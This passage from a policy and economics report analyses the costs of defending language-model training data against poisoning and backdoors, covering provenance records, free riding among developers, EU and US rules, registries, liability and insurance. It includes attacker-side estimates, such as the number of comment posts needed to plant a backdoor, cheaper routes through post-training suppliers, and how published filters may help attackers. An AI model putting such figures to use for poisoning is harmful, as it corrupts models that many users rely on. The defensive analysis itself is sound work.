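The small developer's total of 64 hours is realistic only for a team that uses public datasets and existing tools, and keeps the source information those datasets already contain. A team that only fine-tunes somebody else's model can skip the work on web pages and spend the time checking its own examples. It should also ask the model's supplier what data went into the model. The NSA guidance recommends asking for a formal certificate, though a certificate that the data contains no known poison doesn't rule out poison that nobody has found.

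The large developer should buy each item only if it is likely to prevent more loss than it costs. Comparing page versions costs $50,000, so it would have to cut the $1 million expected loss by at least 5%. A reduction that large seems doubtful if the developer already treats comments separately, so this is the first item to drop. A developer whose employees or contractors can add post-training examples might move the signed record up to second place, because examples added that way bypass the web filters.

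### Signs that the money is misspent

The practice exercise is the best test of whether the records work. Staff should be able to take one document and name every dataset that contains it and every checkpoint trained on it, preferably within a day. If they can't, the developer is paying to store information that won't help in an emergency. Hashes won't help either if no download tool checks them.

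Buying more clean text to dilute a backdoor is probably a waste of money. The NSA guidance, published in May 2025, recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but five months later the 72-model experiment undercut that advice for simple backdoors. Dilution may still help against general sabotage.

A developer should also distrust a monitoring system that reacts only when performance falls. According to the guidance, sudden, dramatic changes are more likely to indicate an attack, while slow ones suggest that the incoming data has drifted. But a backdoor may cause neither kind of change until someone uses its trigger.

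A developer can also distribute its spending badly even when each purchase is reasonable. It might spend $300,000 filtering web pages while accepting post-training examples from a supplier that keeps no record of who wrote them. An attacker would need thousands of web pages to get past the filter, but perhaps fewer than a hundred examples to poison the model through the supplier.

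## Who should pay for protecting shared data

The spending ceilings in the previous section include only the developer's own losses. A developer has no financial reason to count harm to users who never complain, or to other developers who train on the same pages. Website owners have even less reason to act. Spam in a comment section annoys their readers, but they lose nothing when a poisoned comment ends up in a model. Each party can therefore spend an amount that makes sense for itself and still leave the shared data badly protected.

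### One repair, ten developers

Suppose ten developers train on the same crawl, a flaw in it costs each of them an expected $200,000, and fixing the flaw at the source would cost $500,000. The fix would save the developers $2 million in total, four times its cost, but no single developer would pay $500,000 to save $200,000.

If ten developers split the cost of the fix, each pays $50,000. Three developers could also cover the full cost between them, at about $167,000 each, but two could not. Because the fix doesn't need all ten, a developer who expects the others to go ahead does best by staying out. The organisers could say they will cancel the fix unless all ten sign, which would make every signature decisive. But that threat is hard to believe, because if one developer refused, the other nine would still gain by going ahead at about $55,600 each.

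The problem is similar when protection can be bought gradually. Suppose each $100,000 spent on the source removes 63% of the remaining risk, as in the first form of Gordon and Loeb's model. A developer counting only its own expected loss of $200,000 would stop at about $69,000. That halves the risk for all ten developers but leaves them with a combined expected loss of $1 million. If everyone's losses are counted, spending should continue to about $300,000, which would reduce the combined expected loss to $100,000. With a hundred developers, the right amount would be about $530,000, but any one of them would still stop at about $69,000.

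### Which party's effort matters

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), analysed this problem for computer systems that depend on several people's work. Party *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*) × *v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ × *x*ᵢ

where *P* is the probability that the system works and *F* is the effort that counts. In the total-effort case, *F* is the sum of everyone's efforts. In the weakest-link case it is the smallest effort, and in the best-shot case the largest. Varian compares them to a city wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work, a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and a set of walls of which only the highest matters.

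When the parties choose separately, whoever gains most relative to its costs does all the work in both the total-effort and best-shot cases, and the rest do none. That party still does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. In the weakest-link case, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone.

For simple backdoors, websites are close to the weakest-link case. About 16 million pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive probably accept comments without an account, and by the earlier estimate an attacker needs about 6,300 posts. At one post per page, owners would have to close more than 99.9% of those pages to leave the attacker with too few. Graf and colleagues suggest that platforms such as WordPress could help by requiring logins, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments.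 But even if WordPress closed every open page it runs, about 2.4 million would remain, assuming that other platforms are equally open. Attacks that depend on the poisoned share of the training data are closer to the total-effort case, because the attacker needs 51 million posts and every closed page helps.

In Varian's weakest-link case with identical parties, private choices already produce the best result for the group, so free riding isn't the problem. Developers and their users would gain most from closed comment sections, but mostly other people would have to close them. Appeals to millions of website owners are therefore unlikely to achieve much against backdoors. Removing comments when the text is extracted looks more promising, and a developer or dataset maintainer can do it alone.

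Crawlers and dataset maintainers fit the best-shot case. One well-cleaned version of a crawl can serve everyone who trains on it, and a second, worse version adds nothing. It is therefore efficient for whoever can clean the data most cheaply to do it and for everyone to share the cost. This works only for developers who train solely on the clean version. A developer who mixes five datasets may pick up an entire backdoor from the worst of them, so security again depends on the weakest link.

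Developers fit more than one case. A company's careful web filters don't make up for a careless supplier of post-training examples. But reports of poisoned websites from different companies add up, so a shared list of those sites is a total-effort project.

Varian also found that protection is never better, and may be worse, when parties decide in turn than when they all decide at once. A party that commits first can refuse to contribute and leave the work to somebody with less at stake. If a large AI company announced that it would not help to clean a public dataset, a university team might do a smaller version of the job. To avoid this, the organiser of a shared fund should first ask those with the least to gain, even if they say no.

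Pooling money can also change an attacker's decision. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's cost of effort, relative to what it has at stake, is lower than the attacker's. Otherwise the attacker keeps going and the defender has to do as much as it can. Ten developers acting together have ten times as much at stake as one, which cuts their ratio of cost to stake to a tenth. That could discourage some attackers whom no single developer could, though probably not one who can spend $100 for a chance at $1 million.

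### Do published filters help attackers?

Unlike most large companies, open projects publish their data sources and filtering software. The case for publishing them is that outsiders can check what a model was trained on. Nearly everything known about the inclusion probability comes from open pipelines such as those behind Olmo 3 and FineWeb, and no comparable figure exists for a leading commercial model.

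The argument against this is that attackers can read the same material and test their text on the filters before posting it. Graf and colleagues add that nobody has yet analysed how much this helps them.

The limited evidence is mixed. Feedback from the filters didn't significantly help Graf and colleagues' planted comments survive, but changing the page format made a very large difference to the CISPA team's tarpit pages. Knowing the filters' rules apparently does little for someone posting comments on other people's pages, but it may greatly help someone who controls the whole page.

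A developer could avoid much of the conflict between informing auditors and helping attackers by waiting to publish its sources, collection dates and filters until it has finished collecting data for a model. Auditors would get all of this information a few months late, and attackers would learn how the developer filtered the last model. The delay protects the next model only if the developer changes some of its filtering rules between models, which a small team that reuses public software may not be able to do.

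### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the only law discussed here that names data poisoning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them suitably accurate, robust and secure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, this includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. The article doesn't specify a method or a minimum standard, or require anyone to keep provenance records.

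The duty won't apply until at least December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems covered by product-safety law have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

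The scope also narrowed. Software that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Machinery moved to a separate set of rules. Systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none to the wording on poisoning.

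Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to systems according to their use, so a general chatbot trained on web pages may fall outside it. Article 55 puts separate duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including a general cybersecurity duty. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines both sets of requirements.

Developers of general-purpose models also have to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not the model is open source. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary includes the main public datasets, the names of the crawlers, the collection period, and the top 10% of the domains scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The law firm Steptoe's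 *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not change these dates. Since 2 August 2026, a developer that fails to publish a summary has risked a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The domain lists might expose some attackers. Common Crawl's August archive averaged about 53 pages per host, so if developers rank domains by number of pages, a website with 500 captured pages would almost certainly be in the top 10%. A lone attacker's 1,000-page sites could therefore appear on a large company's list, but they would be hard to spot among millions of others, and a small firm's list would omit them. A list of domains also doesn't show which pages the developer kept or when it collected them. According to the law's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

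Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, despite an exhaustive search. When enforcement started in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported much better coverage. But the lab's researchers said the summaries were very hard to find, and that they had come across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

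The nearest thing to a provenance requirement applies to documents that the public doesn't see. Under the European Commission's *Annex 12*, developers must tell companies that build on their models about the "type and provenance of data" and how the developers curated it, where applicable. Technical documentation for the authorities must also cover how the developer obtained and selected the data, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. A general description could satisfy both rules without being detailed enough for anyone to trace a poisoned page.

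The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 15. NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines types of poisoning and describes defences, but it is voluntary. California requires a "high-level summary" of training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and named no specific datasets.

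Federal proposals on training data have mostly concerned copyright. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 would have made developers file a list of the copyrighted works they used, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The TRAIN Act, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena training records. A developer that refused would be presumed to have copied the work unless it could show otherwise. Both bills would encourage record-keeping, but neither is aimed at poisoning.

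| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | General duty to address poisoning | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, public summary | General-purpose models | Disclosure of sources in outline | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones |
| EU, technical documents | General-purpose models | Description of provenance, mostly confidential | August 2025 |
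| California | Generative AI developers | Disclosure in outline | January 2026 |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | Nothing (voluntary guidance) | – |

### Other uses for the same records

A developer that knows where each document came from can also check licences, answer copyright complaints, remove an author's work on request and draw up the EU summary. These uses can justify keeping source records when security alone would not. For example, records that cost the large developer $80,000 would not be worth buying just to prevent an assumed $50,000 of expected loss from poisoning, but they would be if they also saved an assumed $40,000 of legal work.

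Shared datasets and models could be documented much better. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that more than 70% of licences were missing on popular hosting sites, with error rates above 50%. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of Hugging Face, a large model repository, in which only 44.2% of models had a page describing them.

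Copyright and security don't always require the same records. A licence shows that a publisher agreed to the use of a page, but the page may still contain a poisoned comment. A hash can show whether a page has changed, but not who owns it. Some developers may prefer not to keep records, because a detailed list of sources is useful evidence for anyone suing them. Disclosure rules can weaken that incentive if developers would lose more by not having records than by disclosing them.

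### What it would cost to accept only known sources

Most of the attacks described in this report would be much harder if developers trained only on sources they had vetted. But at ten minutes of ordinary work per website, vetting all 40.2 million hosts in the August crawl would cost about $134 million, and vetting 1% of them would cost $1.3 million. The small developer's entire security budget of $7,400 would cover about 2,200 websites. Software could do much of the checking for less, but only by relying on signs of quality that an attacker could imitate.

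Licensing is easier for large companies, which can negotiate with publishers and spread the legal costs over many customers. A rule against training on data from unknown sources could leave small developers with less data or make them depend on larger competitors' models.

New writers and new community websites have no record to check, so their work would be left out of training data until somebody vouched for it. Much of the text in languages with little online could also be left out.

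Many known sources are also restricting crawlers. In a 2024 follow-up covering 14,000 web domains, the Data Provenance Initiative examined C4, a public training dataset. Within a year, website owners had used instructions to crawlers to fully restrict about 5% of its tokens, and 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources. Well-maintained sites are probably harder to poison than abandoned ones, so a developer that respects these restrictions and pays nobody may be left with data that is easier to poison. Paying licence fees would therefore reduce the risk of poisoning somewhat, as well as giving the developer permission to use the data.

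A less drastic policy is to cap the number of pages taken from each new website for pretraining and refuse unknown sources only for post-training.

### Registries, public money, liability and insurance

A shared registry looks like the best first step. Developers would report poisoned sources to a common list, and an independent body would check the reports and publish hashes of clean datasets. Listing the address behind the Poison Fountain documents, for example, could have protected every participant. The registry could also vet each website once, instead of ten developers each doing it separately. In the ten-developer example, $50,000 from each would pay for the fix.

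Membership fees don't stop free riding if the registry's list of poisoned websites is public, and a private list excludes the small developers who need it most. The registry could charge members by revenue and give small teams free access. Website owners would also need a way to appeal a listing, because a firm could report a competitor's honest website as poisoned. The registry would have to withhold some details, since attackers would read a public list to learn which of their sites had been found.

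Public money suits work that benefits everyone who uses an archive, including developers whom nobody can identify or charge. It could pay for source-level fixes, independent audits, and data in languages that offer companies little revenue. Governments can free ride as well, because a cleaner Common Crawl helps developers in every country. Public funding also carries a political risk, because a government that pays for a list of trusted sources may want to choose the sources, and state-approved text is already common in some languages' training data. Grants to an independent body that publishes its reasons for every exclusion would reduce this risk but not remove it.

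Liability could make developers take harm to users into account. In the total-effort case, Varian shows that the best fine equals the harm to everyone else and falls on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. For a flaw in a shared crawl, that may be a non-profit archive that could not pay the fine and might close. Holding developers responsible is more practical. Strict liability, under which they pay whether or not they were careful, generally fails in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule works better because a party that meets a set standard of care owes nothing, and everyone knows from the standard what level of care to aim for. A court or regulator could start with a standard of hash checks, source records and a rehearsed recovery plan.

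The main obstacle to liability is proof. The victim would have to show that poisoned training data caused the bad answer, rather than a search result or an ordinary mistake, and the attacker will usually be anonymous. If victims could prove only one case in ten, damages would have to be ten times the harm to give developers the same incentive as if every case were proved. Requiring developers to keep records would therefore help liability work, as long as they couldn't use missing records as a defence.

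Insurance spreads losses but is hard to price. For the large developer described earlier, with one serious attack every three years and $100 million at stake, the expected loss is anywhere from about $43,000 to $19 million a year. Developers would also tend to suffer losses at the same time. If each of the ten developers has a 10% chance of losing $2 million in a year, an insurer covering all of them expects to pay $2 million a year. But if the losses come from a flaw they all share, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $20 million in a year when attackers exploit it.

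The same concentration gives an insurer a reason to act that no single developer has. An insurer that covered three of the ten developers could pay $500,000 for the fix and would expect to save $600,000 in claims.
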